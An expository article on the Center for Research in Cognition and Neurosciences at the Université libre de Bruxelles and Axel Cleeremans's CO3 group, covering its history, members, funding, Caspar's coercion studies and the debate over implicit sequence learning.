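# The CRCN and Axel Cleeremans's CO3 group at the Université libre de Bruxelles: history, people, funding and research

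## How the centre came about and how it is organised

The Center for Research in Cognition and Neurosciences (CRCN) is part of the psychology faculty of the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), a French-speaking university in Brussels. It dates from 2012 and has about 60 members in five research units. One of these is the Consciousness, Cognition and Computation group (CO3). The group started in 1993 under a different name, and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans has led it since then.

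CO3 studies how conscious mental processes differ from unconscious ones. According to CRCN's *Consciousness, Cognition & Computation Group*, a description that seems to date from the mid-2010s, the group has always worked on implicit learning, which means picking up regularities without intending to and without being fully able to say what one has learned. The usual example is children, who speak grammatically years before they can state a rule of grammar. More recently the group has turned to phenomenal experience, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state, as distinct from what the state lets one do. When a toothache sends someone to the dentist, for example, the phenomenal experience is the pain they feel. On his website, Cleeremans states the newer question as "What is the function of phenomenal experience?"

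Two funding bodies recur in the group's history. The FRS-FNRS, the research fund of French-speaking Belgium, pays for projects and also employs researchers who work at universities, including Cleeremans, the head of CO3. According to his CV, *Vita* (Cleeremans, 2019), he became a research associate of the fund in 1993, a senior research associate in 2002 and a research director in 2006. *New FNRS Mandates*, an announcement from GIGA, a research institute at the University of Liège, lists the same three ranks. Cleeremans has also taught in ULB's Faculty of Philosophy and Letters since 1995 and has the title of professor. The second body, the European Research Council (ERC), is the European Union's funder of research that scientists propose themselves. Each of its Advanced Grants supports one established researcher for one five-year project, and Cleeremans has won two. EXPERIENCE, the website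 of the second project, dates them 2014–2019 and 2022–2027.

### From one laboratory to five units

Psychology at ULB began in 1948 as a department of the Faculty of Philosophy, Arts and Letters. The university recruited a Frenchman, André Ombredane, as its first full professor of the subject, and he set up a Laboratoire de Psychologie. He was a medical doctor who had been an intern at a psychiatric hospital, and he also had a doctorate in philosophy from the Sorbonne. According to CRCN's *About*, a history of the centre that its staff wrote around 2014, his interests included aphasia, mental testing, social anthropology and animal behaviour. For example, one of the laboratory's late papers, *Speed and Accuracy of Performance of an African Native Population* (Ombredane, Bertelson and Noirot, 1958), compared African participants with Belgian children on a paper-and-pencil test of perception.

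Ombredane died in 1958 and his laboratory split into separate laboratories for industrial psychology, differential psychology (the study of how individuals differ) and experimental psychology. Paul Bertelson, Ombredane's former assistant, ran the experimental laboratory from 1959 until he retired in 1991.

Bertelson had spent time at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, where he worked with Donald Broadbent on how people prepare for an action and how the order of signals changes the speed of their responses. One of his main results was the repetition effect, in which people respond faster to a signal when it is the same as the previous one. This kind of research, called mental chronometry, uses reaction times to work out what the mind does and in what order. CRCN counts the Brussels laboratory of the 1960s among the first in the field. Eliane Noirot, another of Ombredane's assistants,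 led the laboratory's animal research. Her 1958 thesis was on maternal behaviour in mice.

Bertelson's students soon moved on from reaction times. Jesus Alegria and Daniel Holender both wrote theses in 1975 on how people prepare to respond, but Alegria later studied how deaf children learn to read and spell, and Holender how people process words and their meanings. Monique Radeau studied how the senses combine. José Morais began with differences between the two ears and the two halves of the brain. Then, in a 1979 paper with Luz Cary, Alegria and Bertelson, he asked whether adults who had never learned to read are aware of speech as a string of separate sounds. By the 1980s the laboratory worked mostly on language, especially word recognition, and that decade's theses covered Braille, deaf children's reading and the perception of music. Three consecutive grants from the Concerted Research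 Actions, a Belgian scheme for university teams, supported work on reading and language from 1985 to 2000.

Holender's move to word meaning led him to a subject that later became central to CO3. In 1986 he published a long, highly cited critique in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* of the claim that people can process a word's meaning without being aware of the word. Brussels thus had a well-known sceptic about unconscious processing five years before Cleeremans came back from the United States. Holender was later one of the examiners of the thesis on learning and consciousness that Cleeremans submitted in 2001 for the *agrégation*, a postdoctoral degree.

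According to his CV, Cleeremans worked in the Laboratoire de Psychologie Industrielle et Commerciale from October 1986 to August 1987 and again from 1991 to 1993. This appears to be the industrial laboratory of 1958 under a longer name. Guy Karnas, who supervised his first thesis in 1986, still gave the same laboratory as his affiliation in a later conference paper (Karnas and Karnas, 1995). Cleeremans did not come out of Bertelson's experimental laboratory, although the centre's history introduces him partway through its account of that laboratory.

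The 1986 thesis was about implicit and explicit knowledge in the control of complex systems. The subject suits an industrial laboratory, because people who run a complicated machine may do it competently and still be unable to explain how. Others at ULB had already looked at work of this kind. Véronique de Keyser, then a researcher in Jean-Marie Faverge's laboratory, defended a doctoral thesis in 1974 on workers' experience of automated systems, according to an award nomination at the International Ergonomics Association (IEA, 2004). Faverge had written a book on job analysis with Ombredane. He was also president of the psychology faculty, which had been only a school until the upheavals of May 1968, as the social psychologist Marcel Bolle De Bal recalls in a memoir, *Tribulations de la psychosociologie dans une université francophone* (Bolle De Bal, 2006).

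So CO3 descends from Ombredane's laboratory through the industrial branch, at least if one follows its leader's career. It is unclear whether the 1993 unit formally split off from the industrial laboratory or started from scratch. The two branches also had links. Bertelson and Alegria examined the 1986 thesis, and in 1987 Cleeremans visited Broadbent at Oxford, with whom Bertelson had worked in Cambridge three decades before.

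Cleeremans studied at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh between his two spells in the industrial laboratory. He took his doctorate there in 1991 under James McClelland, a pioneer of neural network models of the mind, with a thesis on how people learn sequences. He returned to Brussels that year with FNRS funding. The CRCN lists him as a research associate from 1991, but he lists himself as a senior research assistant until 1993, which is more likely to be right. The Séminaire de Recherche en Sciences Cognitives, or Cognitive Science Research Unit, began in 1993. Cleeremans uses that name for his posts up to 2006 and "CO3" afterwards, so the name probably changed around then.

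The experimental laboratory, which Morais had taken over from Bertelson, split up in 2000. Its members formed two new units, one for language and development (LCLD) and one for cognitive neuroscience (UNESCOG). In 2006 Philippe Peigneux took up a chair in clinical neuropsychology, and his neuropsychology and neuroimaging unit (UR2NF) became the fourth unit. Wim Gevers arrived in 2009. A fifth unit followed, first called Action, Bias and Control and later Cognitive Science for Society (CS4S).

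The five groups merged into the CRCN in 2012. Around 2014, the CRCN explained that they had merged because they already collaborated a good deal and shared grants. That is surely part of the reason, but the CRCN's website also says that the faculty set up its other research centres in the same year, so the merger also looks like part of a wider reorganisation. Members spent the next two years working on common aims, methods and a visual identity, a process they called "collective soul-searching", and the CRCN announced the launch of its website on 26 May 2014.

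### The units, their equipment and the neuroscience institute

The names and heads below come from the centre's website as of September 2026. Some of the surrounding text there is much older, but the list has been updated since about 2014. Alain Content still headed the language laboratory then, and Fabienne Chetail, who heads it now, only joined in October of that year.

| Unit | Head | Subject |
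|---|---|---|
| Consciousness, Cognition and Computation group (CO3) | Axel Cleeremans | Conscious and unconscious processing, especially in learning |
| Neuropsychology and Functional Imaging Research Group (UR2NF) | Philippe Peigneux | Memory, learning and sleep |
| Laboratoire Cognition Langage et Développement (LCLD) | Fabienne Chetail | Spoken language, reading and deafness |
| Unité de Recherche en Neurosciences Cognitives (UNESCOG) | Régine Kolinsky | How culture, literacy included, affects the way people process information |
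| Cognitive Science for Society (CS4S) | Wim Gevers | Cognitive control and the sense of number |

The subjects given for the units are approximate. UR2NF's keywords come from ESRS's *UR2NF*, an entry in the directory of the European Sleep Research Society, and those for CS4S come from research it announced in CRCN's *News & Events* in 2020 and 2023. Membership can also overlap. The university's research inventory lists Cécile Colin, who works on hearing, in both Chetail's unit and Kolinsky's. The list for Kolinsky's unit also includes Gevers, possibly because it dates from before he had his own unit.

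The units share mainly equipment. Around 2014 the centre won a large-equipment grant from the FRS-FNRS, which it used along with money from ULB to rebuild its experimental facilities. The description of these facilities on CRCN's website, parts of which date from 2015 or earlier, lists booths for behavioural experiments, an eye-tracking platform, a laboratory for testing babies, a laboratory that records electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and muscles (EMG), and near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light shone through the skull to track changes in blood oxygen. It also mentions a sleep laboratory "forthcoming in 2015". The baby laboratory, at least, was still active in October 2025, when the centre reported press coverage of it.

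Users of this equipment must either show that they have the necessary expertise or train with CRCN members, according to *Center for Research in Cognition and Neurosciences*, an entry in the equipment catalogue of CIVIS, a European university alliance to which ULB belongs. Academic use within ULB is free apart from a contribution to running costs. Outside researchers need a specific agreement and the approval of a management committee, and they are then invoiced.

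CRCN researchers have access to large brain scanners at the Erasme University Hospital through the ULB Neuroscience Institute (UNI). The hospital's functional brain-mapping laboratory has a 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner for functional imaging, a positron emission tomography scanner, and a magnetoencephalography system, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. WIN Health's *ULB (Brussels) inaugurates Neuroscience Institute (UNI)*, an undated report from the institute's opening, gives its size as 17 research groups and more than 150 researchers from four faculties: medicine, science, motor sciences, and psychology and education. UNI's research ranges from molecules and single neurons to behaviour, with the CRCN at the psychological end.

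The centre therefore belongs to both the faculty and UNI. ULB's inventory lists Cleeremans's unit under both the faculty's research centre and UNI. For some years he helped run the centre, the faculty and UNI. Pierre Vanderhaeghen was UNI's director when it opened. Cleeremans was its vice-director from 2012 to 2016 and became director in 2017. From 2014 he was also the faculty's vice-dean for research.

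In a 2020 interview, *The Center for Research in Cognition & Neurosciences*, Cleeremans said the centre had a dozen professors, about ten postdoctoral researchers and about 35 doctoral students, who together produced between 50 and 70 publications a year. That is about 57 people, close to the "about 60" given in the centre's history from around 2014, so the CRCN seems to have changed little in size over its first eight years. He divided its research into four lines: learning and memory, with sleep as a large part; consciousness, for which CO3 is best known; language, deafness and number; and the control of behaviour and decision-making.

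### Who directs the centre

Cleeremans directed the CRCN from its creation in 2012, apparently until 2019. His CV of December 2019 dates the post 2012–2019, while the same list gives no end date for the posts he still held, including the UNI directorship.

Yet the 2020 interview introduces him as director. A May 2026 copy of ULB's research inventory lists him as the person in charge of the centre. In August and September 2026, the centre's website still described him as its head, both in its general description and in his staff entry, *Axel Cleeremans*. I would not put much weight on the website alone.

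The general description includes the sleep laboratory due in 2015, and the staff entry lists a grant that ended in 2019 as current.

The EXPERIENCE site is better evidence. Its biography of Cleeremans describes him in the present tense as the centre's director, and it was written or revised well after the supposed end of his term, since it covers the ERC grant that began in 2022. The same team page lists a postdoctoral researcher who arrived in February 2026. The only evidence against this is the Silbersalz Festival's undated biography, *Prof Axel Cleeremans*, which mentions his roles at CO3 and UNI but no post at the CRCN.

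Most likely, he is still director or is director again, and 2019 marks the end of one term. A second term would explain the dates, but this is a guess. No other director's name has turned up for the years since.

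## Who has worked in CO3 and who has paid for it

Much of CO3 is now the team for EXPERIENCE, Cleeremans's second ERC project. On his website, Cleeremans calls the group of 2023–2028 the "EXPERIENCE" lab and the group of 2014–2019 the "RADICAL" lab, after his first ERC project. The EXPERIENCE team page lists two postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students. Most of them study valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience.

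Medha Shekhar, one of the postdocs, came from the Georgia Institute of Technology, where she studied how people judge their own mental processes. In Brussels she uses behavioural experiments, brain imaging and computer models to study the role of valence in conscious experience. Gabriel Brandolini joined in February 2026 from Melbourne, where he wrote his doctoral thesis on the dimensionality of positive valence (roughly, whether pleasantness is one thing or several).

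Among the doctoral students, Inès Mentec tests whether all conscious experiences have a valence and whether only conscious ones do. Léa Moncoucy studies whether experience is valuable in itself. Lena Lange asks whether one needs subjective experience to be motivated at all, and Anastassia Loukianov studies how experiences affect behaviour and the body. Their earlier degrees are in fields including artificial intelligence, philosophy, biology and neuropsychology, and only Loukianov took hers at ULB. The CRCN advertised the project's first two doctoral posts in September 2022. Mentec and Moncoucy started early in 2023, and Lange and Loukianov about a year later.

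Two postdocs have left. Krzysztof Dołęga, a philosopher, worked on the conceptual side of the project and returned to Ruhr University Bochum. Ivan Ivanchei studied valence in conscious perception. He had also worked on how conscious and unconscious processes interact in implicit learning, the group's original subject.

### From sequence learning to decisions and agency

In his CV, Cleeremans (2019) lists 22 people who had completed doctorates under him by December 2019. He also lists 16 postdocs, three of whom had done their doctorates with him. The table gives some of the better-documented careers. The posts shown for the last three people date from 2019 and may have changed.

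| Name | Thesis subject or role | Year | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnaud Destrebecqz | Direct and indirect measures of implicit learning | 2000 | Faculty member, CRCN |
| Vinciane Gaillard | Consciousness and control in sequence learning | 2007 | Director of Research and Innovation, European University Association |
| Antoine Pasquali | Learning with and without consciousness | 2009 | Not known |
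| Damien Brevers | Pathological gambling | 2012 | Assistant professor, UCLouvain |
| Stéphane Doyen | Social priming | 2014 | Chief data scientist, Omniscient Neurotechnology |
| Bert Windey | Whether consciousness comes in degrees | 2014 | Not known |
| Emilie Caspar | The sense of being an agent | 2015 | Professor, Ghent University |
| Irene Cogliati Dezza | When to explore and when to stick with what one knows | 2018 | Professor, ULB (CS4S) |
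| Andrew Bremner | Postdoc | 2004–2005 | Lecturer, Goldsmiths (2019) |
| Bert Timmermans | Postdoc | 2007–2009 | Lecturer, University of Aberdeen (2019) |
| Filip Van Opstal | Postdoc | 2014–2016 | Assistant professor, University of Amsterdam (2019) |

Destrebecqz stayed closest to the original subject. He still works on the basic mechanisms of learning, and in 2010/11 he and Julie Bertels founded ULB's baby laboratory with FRS-FNRS money, according to ACTE's *Arnaud Destrebecqz*, a profile from another ULB research group. Brevers still studies addiction, along with habits in sport and elsewhere, according to In-Mind's *Damien Brevers*. ULB's repository dates his thesis, Brevers (2012), *Neurocognitive exploration of pathological gambling*, to 2012, but Cleeremans dates it to 2013. Others left academic research. The European University Association promoted Gaillard from deputy director of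 her unit. Doyen co-founded the brain-mapping company where he works, according to ANT Neuro, a maker of brain-recording equipment.

The group's thesis topics shifted away from learning. Five of the six theses completed by 2009 have "learning" in the title, and the sixth, by Cédric Laloyaux, is about how people detect changes with and without awareness. Only three of the 16 completed between 2012 and 2019 have "learning" in the title. This exaggerates the shift a little, since Ana Franco's 2012 thesis on the statistical processing of speech is close to implicit learning, but most of the later theses are about other topics, such as conscious perception, hypnosis and placebos, or perceptual decisions.

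This change began before the ERC grant RADICAL, which started in 2014. By the end of that year, students had already finished theses on gambling, social priming and hypnosis, which they must have begun several years earlier.

Cogliati Dezza's thesis, which belongs to the later group, was about the exploration–exploitation dilemma, the choice between an option known to be good and others that might be better. The title's example is someone who always orders vanilla ice cream and wonders about pistachio. According to the CRCN's *An ERC grant for our new professor, Irene Cogliati Dezza*, Cogliati Dezza returned to the centre in autumn 2024 with a permanent position in Wim Gevers's unit, CS4S, rather than in CO3.

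In September 2025 Cogliati Dezza won a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant, which funds early-career researchers. The grant is for WiseSeek, a five-year project on why people keep reading bad news that makes them feel worse, due to start in 2026. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants 2025* (2025) lists WiseSeek under the human mind panel, which had also funded RADICAL.

CORDIS's *Why we keep scrolling through bad news* summarises the proposal, which starts from the idea that people learn to value information much as they learn to value other rewards, and that this learning can go wrong. Cogliati Dezza plans to measure split-second changes in dopamine in conscious people, and to use drugs to test whether dopamine helps set the value of information. The project will also test whether redirecting people's attention changes what they choose to read. It extends the thesis fairly directly,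 since exploring is a way of getting information.

### Caspar's study of coercion

Caspar wrote her thesis on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. She also spent a year and a half in Patrick Haggard's laboratory at University College London (UCL), according to CRCN's *Emilie Caspar*. Caspar, Cleeremans, Haggard and Julia Christensen then studied what happens to this feeling when people follow orders.

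In Stanley Milgram's research of the 1960s, many volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person what seemed to be painful electric shocks. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) asked whether people who obey such orders really feel less in control or only claim this later to escape blame. Asking them directly would not settle this, because they have a reason to play down their control.

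The researchers therefore used an indirect measure called temporal binding. People who press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards judge the delay to be shorter if they pressed deliberately than if someone else pushed their finger down. A longer estimate thus counts as a sign of less agency.

For the first experiment, the team recruited 60 female students in pairs and kept 58 in the analysis. One member of each pair was the "agent" and the other the "victim", and they swapped roles halfway through. In one group, the agent could earn five pence by taking it from the victim, and in the other by giving the victim a painful shock that made her hand twitch visibly. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and both women wrote down how long they thought the delay was. For 60 trials, the agent chose freely whether to harm the victim while the experimenter looked elsewhere.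 For another 60, the experimenter stood next to the agent and told her each time what to do.

When agents could choose freely, they took money in about 34 of the 60 trials and gave shocks in about 31. They estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The estimate under orders was about the same as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger onto the key. The effect of orders did not clearly depend on whether the agent did harm on a given trial, so being under orders seems to matter more than unease about the result.

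A second experiment, with shocks only, used data from 20 women and added EEG. Time estimates again rose under orders, from 366 to about 425 milliseconds, and the brain's early response to the tone was about a quarter weaker. On average, the women rated their responsibility at 87% for free choices, 35% for orders and 18% when the experimenter moved their finger. They therefore felt somewhat more responsible under orders than when they were moved passively, even though their time estimates under orders resembled those for passive movement.

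The study has some obvious weaknesses. All the participants were female students. In the first experiment, the free-choice trials always came before the orders, so that agents would not copy the pattern of the orders when choosing freely. As a result, anything that lengthens estimates over a session, such as tiredness, could be mistaken for an effect of coercion. Swapping roles also let participants retaliate, and those who had received more shocks as victims gave more as agents.

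Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) fixed several of these problems in a replication at Utrecht University, *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*. They ran the money version online with men as well as women, used a sham victim so that nobody swapped roles, and recorded the orders in advance. Some participants started with the orders and others with free choices. The effect appeared in both groups, but it was only 21 milliseconds, about a third of the original 67. The team thinks testing people online adds noise, which may have hidden part of the effect. They also did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

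The original group had more trouble repeating its result in a brain scanner. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) found that orders had no average effect on the time estimates of 25 people inside the scanner, and an effect of about 16 milliseconds on those of their partners, who did the task outside it. But in both groups, people's ratings of their own responsibility fell by more than 60% under orders. These ratings, which the group had considered the less trustworthy measure in 2016, have therefore given the more consistent result.

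Researchers also disagree about what temporal binding measures. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* notes that it can occur whenever people see one event as the cause of another, even when nobody acts on purpose. This does not by itself explain the coercion effect, because the key press caused the tone in both conditions. But a difference in attention, for example, might lengthen the estimates without any change in the sense of agency. It is fairly clear that people under orders feel less responsible, but less clear that their basic experience of acting changes.

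The 2016 study won its four authors that year's Evens Foundation Science Prize. In a follow-up with three roles, *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard found that commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they used someone else to deliver the shocks. Caspar now leads the Moral and Social Brain Lab at Ghent, according to Berlin Science Week's *Emilie Caspar*. Her recent work includes brain recordings of former genocide perpetrators and rescuers in Rwanda, as described in Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed when asked to obey* (2026).

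### Salaries and grants

The coercion study drew on most of the kinds of funding that have supported CO3. The FRS-FNRS supported Caspar and employed Cleeremans, and a Belgian research network and RADICAL provided further funds. Haggard and Christensen had British funding and another ERC grant.

The oldest funding is from FRS-FNRS posts. Cleeremans had his first in 1986 and another for two of his years at Carnegie Mellon. He has held them without a break since 1991, so CO3 has presumably never needed a project grant to pay his salary. The CRCN announced FRS-FNRS posts for Alison Mary in 2023 and Péter Simor in 2025.

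Funding for experiments was modest at first. In the 1990s the fund gave Cleeremans two project grants for work on implicit learning, one shared with Alain Content. He lists the amounts in euros, which must be conversions from Belgian francs.

Larger sums came through consortia, in which several universities share a grant. Cleeremans co-led an EU project on measuring consciousness, with partners including Geraint Rees and Steven Laureys. He then coordinated a network on conscious and unconscious learning for BELSPO, the Belgian federal science policy office. The network included researchers from Ghent, Leuven, Louvain and Sussex, as well as Haggard in London. The group has also used consortium money for research on subjects other than consciousness. The Walloon Region funded FOOD4GUT, a project on diet and obesity. Under the Concerted Research Actions (ARC) scheme, the group worked with the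 roboticist Marco Dorigo on how swarms of robots can make decisions together and keep working when key members fail.

The amounts in the table below are those Cleeremans lists, except for the last few grants. The amounts for RADICAL and EXPERIENCE come from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, whose entry for EXPERIENCE is titled *Are you experienced?*. The amount for HOTTEST comes from the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*.

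| Grant | Funder | Years | Total | ULB share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms of implicit learning | FRS-FNRS | 1993–1997 | €37,000 | Not stated |
| Computational model of elementary learning | FRS-FNRS | 1995–1998 | €26,000 | Not stated |
| Measuring Consciousness | European Commission | 2006–2010 | €2.1 million | €400,000 |
| Conscious and unconscious learning | BELSPO | 2012–2017 | €2.5 million | €900,000 |
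| FOOD4GUT | Walloon Region | 2014–2019 | €2.7 million | €620,000 |
| RADICAL | ERC | 2014–2019 | €2,286,316 | All |
| Swarm intelligence | ARC, through ULB | 2018–2023 | €700,000 | Not stated |
| EXPERIENCE | ERC | 2022–2027 or 2023–2028 | €2,303,531 | All |
| HOTTEST | Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2023–2026 | $3,207,052 | Not stated |

RADICAL was worth about 36 times as much as the two FRS-FNRS project grants together (€2,286,316 against €63,000). It also brought ULB about two and a half times as much as the BELSPO network did, although the network's total budget was larger. ULB's share of a consortium grant may overstate what reached CO3, because other groups at the university may have received some of it.

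The factor of 36 does not measure the growth of the group's whole budget, because it leaves out inflation, FRS-FNRS salaries and the personal fellowships that some doctoral students and postdocs bring with them. It also skips the years just before the ERC funded the group, when its grants were already much larger than the small ones of the 1990s. From 2002 to 2006, Cleeremans and Marc Dominicy shared an institutional grant of €640,000 for work on perception, intention and action. A Concerted Research Action of the same size then funded work on how culture shapes the mind.

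Even so, RADICAL changed how the group worked. Cleeremans told FNRS.news in 2021 (*Consciousness as learning*) that he had applied to the ERC three times before he got the grant. He said it allowed him to run a whole laboratory and spared him hours of applying for much smaller sums. He was by then president of the Association of ERC Grantees, so he was not a neutral judge, but the group's recruitment supports his account. In February 2015, about a year into the grant, CO3 advertised three doctoral posts at once.

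The EXPERIENCE grant is almost exactly the same size as RADICAL in cash terms, so it is worth somewhat less after inflation. Sources differ on its dates: the project's site gives 2022–2027, Cleeremans's website gives 2023–2028 for the team, and the EU's reporting periods begin in January 2023. The most likely explanation is that some people count from the award, which CRCN announced in April 2022, and others from the start of work.

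HOTTEST has the largest budget of the recent projects, but it is not mainly a Brussels grant. It is an adversarial collaboration directed by Stephen Fleming of UCL and co-directed by Cleeremans, in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments that could distinguish between the theories. The foundation's funding ran from December 2023 to 30 November 2026.

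## The first position: people learn sequences they cannot fully report

The first of the group's three positions is that people learn the structure of a sequence without trying to, that they learn more of it than they can report, and that one simple kind of learning is enough to explain this. Cleeremans developed this position with McClelland at Carnegie Mellon before the group existed, then brought it back to Brussels, where CO3 defended it through the 1990s. The main dispute has been over whether people learn more than they can report, because it is hard to prove that someone is unaware of something they have learned.

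### Sixty thousand key presses

Most of the evidence comes from the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987. On each trial, a light or dot appears at one of several positions on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The experimenter does not mention that the positions follow a sequence. Everyone gets faster with practice, partly because they get used to the keys. To test whether they have also learned the sequence, the experimenter switches to random positions or a different sequence. If people slow down, they must have learned something about the original one.

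*Learning the Structure of Event Sequences* (Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) used a much more complicated sequence than most earlier studies. Six staff and students at Carnegie Mellon each completed 60,000 recorded trials over 20 sessions, in a task with six positions and six keys. The participants thought the study was about practice and motor performance.

The sequence came from a finite-state grammar, which works like a small map of one-way roads. The computer started at a junction, picked one of the roads out of it at random, showed the dot for that road, and did the same at the next junction. Each position belonged to two roads, so the same dot could have different successors depending on the route so far. On 15% of trials the computer replaced the correct dot with a random one. These replacements made the sequence very hard to memorise and let the researchers compare expected and unexpected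 dots at every point.

The gap between response times to correct and random dots widened over the 20 sessions. To find out how many earlier dots people were using, Cleeremans and McClelland looked at places where the last two dots were identical and only the third-last determined what could come next. In those places, people's speed advantage for correct dots grew from about 11 milliseconds in the first eight sessions to 23 in the last eight. Cleeremans and McClelland found no sign that anyone used the fourth-last dot. In a second experiment, six other people had to retain information across three irrelevant dots, and after the same amount of practice they responded to correct and incorrect dots almost equally fast (385 and 388 milliseconds).

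The participants were partly aware of the structure. In interviews after the first experiment, all six said they had noticed dots alternating between positions, and five could say which positions, but they thought the rest was random. They had sometimes tried to use the alternations to get ahead, but felt that this made them slower and less accurate. The second group had to predict the next dot, and got between 23% and 26% right when it followed the grammar, against 17% for guessing. Cleeremans and McClelland concluded that awareness of some patterns is a side effect of learning and plays no significant part in it. Interviews with six people cannot support a conclusion that strong, and critics soon attacked this kind of evidence.

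### A network that remembers its own last state

The 1991 paper also proposed a mechanism, the simple recurrent network, which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had introduced a few years before. The network receives one item at a time and learns to predict the next. In this version, it has one input unit and one output unit for each position, with a layer of 15 "hidden" units between them. It also has context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous step.

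On each trial the network turns on the input unit for the current dot and computes:

h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t − 1))

y(t) = f(V h(t))

Here x(t) is the current dot, h(t) is the activity of the hidden units, h(t − 1) is the copy held in the context units, and y(t) is the prediction for the next dot. W, U and V are the strengths of the connections between layers, and f squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. When the next dot arrives, the network measures its error E and changes every connection strength w by a small amount in the direction that would have reduced the error:

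Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Finally, the network copies h(t) into the context units and moves on.

In the repeating sequence 1-2-3-4-2, 1-2 is followed by 3, but 4-2 is followed by 1. After a 2, a learner who remembers only the last item can do no better than give 3 and 1 equal odds. In the network, though, h(t − 1) is different after a 1 than after a 4, so the same 2 produces two slightly different hidden patterns. At first the difference is too small to matter, and the network also predicts 3 and 1 about equally. As the network adjusts its connections in response to its errors, the difference grows until one pattern activates the output for 3 and the other activates the output for 1.

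Each hidden pattern carries a trace of the one before it, so the network can gradually learn to use items from further back too. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* that the hidden units came to encode whatever in the entire path so far was useful for prediction.

As a model of the six participants, the plain network did badly. Its responses depended almost entirely on the sequence, while people's also depended on what they had just done. A key that someone had just pressed, for example, was 60 to 90 milliseconds faster to press again. Cleeremans and McClelland therefore added two short-lived effects. One was a rapidly fading extra change to the connections after each trial. The other was a lingering readiness r to press each key:

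r(t) = a(t) + (1 − a(t)) × 0.5 × r(t − 1)

where a(t) is the network's own support for the key. If the network supports a key at 0.4 and the person has just pressed it, so that r(t − 1) is 1, readiness rises to 0.7. With these additions the model explained about 81% of the variation in people's response times late in training. This is impressive, but the researchers found the extra effects by exploring the same data and chose some of the settings by trial and error, so the fit probably flatters the model somewhat.

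They also used it to argue against the idea that people have two separate ways of learning sequences. In 1990 Asher Cohen, Richard Ivry and Steven Keele had found that people counting tones at the same time could still learn a sequence like 1-2-3-4-5, where each item has only one successor, but not one like 1-2-3-1-3-2. They suggested that one mechanism links neighbouring items and another, which needs more attention, builds up larger units. Cleeremans and McClelland reproduced much the same pattern with a single network by adding random noise to simulate the distraction. This removes one reason to assume two mechanisms, though it does not prove that people have only one.

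All the network's knowledge is in its connections and shows only in its responses, so it cannot report what it has learned. This made it a natural model of implicit learning, but it could not explain why people become aware of some patterns and not others.

### How to test whether someone is unaware

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that "human learning is almost invariably accompanied by conscious awareness". They objected to studies that relied on what people say, mainly because people may keep quiet about knowledge they are unsure of, and because the experimenter may ask about the wrong thing, such as a rule, when the participant has done well by remembering a few fragments. Shanks and others preferred tests in which people predict the next item or pick out familiar fragments, and participants usually showed knowledge of the sequence on these tests.

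Destrebecqz and Cleeremans replied that these tests have the opposite fault. Someone can choose the right key on a hunch, so a good score does not prove that the knowledge is conscious. In a 2001 study, they used a method devised by the memory researcher Larry Jacoby. Participants first try to reproduce the sequence, guessing where necessary, and then try to produce a different one. People who know the sequence consciously should be able to avoid it. If fragments of it still appear more often than chance would predict, some of the knowledge is outside their control.

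Twenty-four ULB students pressed keys in response to a dot that appeared in one of four positions, following a repeating 12-item sequence for most of 1,440 trials. Predicting the next position always required knowing the previous two. For half the students, the next dot appeared 250 milliseconds after each key press. For the other half it appeared immediately, which was meant to leave no time for conscious preparation. Near the end, everyone did one block with a different sequence. They then produced 96 key presses under each instruction and rated sequence fragments as old or new.

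| Measure | 250-millisecond pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing when the sequence changed | 100 ms | 68 ms |
| Trained triplets produced while trying to avoid them | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| Triplets from the other sequence produced in the same test | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Could tell old fragments from new | Yes | No |

The maximum number of triplets was 94, and chance was about 31. Both groups had clearly learned the sequence, and both produced it more often than chance when asked to. Only the group that had trained with a pause could avoid producing it, while the other group produced about as much of it when trying to avoid it as when trying to reproduce it. Tim Curran called the evidence "compelling" in a commentary, *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition* (2001).

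The study was also small, with 12 people in each group, and the crucial difference between 37.7 and 31.6 only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. Rünger (2012) pointed out in *How sequence learning creates explicit knowledge* that the pause differed during the tests as well as during training, so this design makes it impossible to tell which of the two mattered.

Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks then failed to replicate the result in 2004, as did Elisabeth Norman, Mark Price and Simon Duff in 2006. Fu, Fu and Dienes summarise both attempts in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness* (2007). Without a pause, participants produced more of the sequence when trying to produce it than when trying to avoid it, and when trying to avoid it they produced about as much of it as of an untrained comparison sequence. The critics thought the Brussels study had been too small to detect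 the control its participants had. Stefaniak, Willems and colleagues (2008) also cite the 2004 result as evidence that people can have conscious access to what they learn without a pause.

The replications could have missed a real effect. Fu and colleagues estimated that Wilkinson and Shanks had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and that Norman's team had a 75% chance. Both replications would miss an effect that large only about one time in 20. But small studies often overestimate effects, and a smaller effect would be easier to miss.

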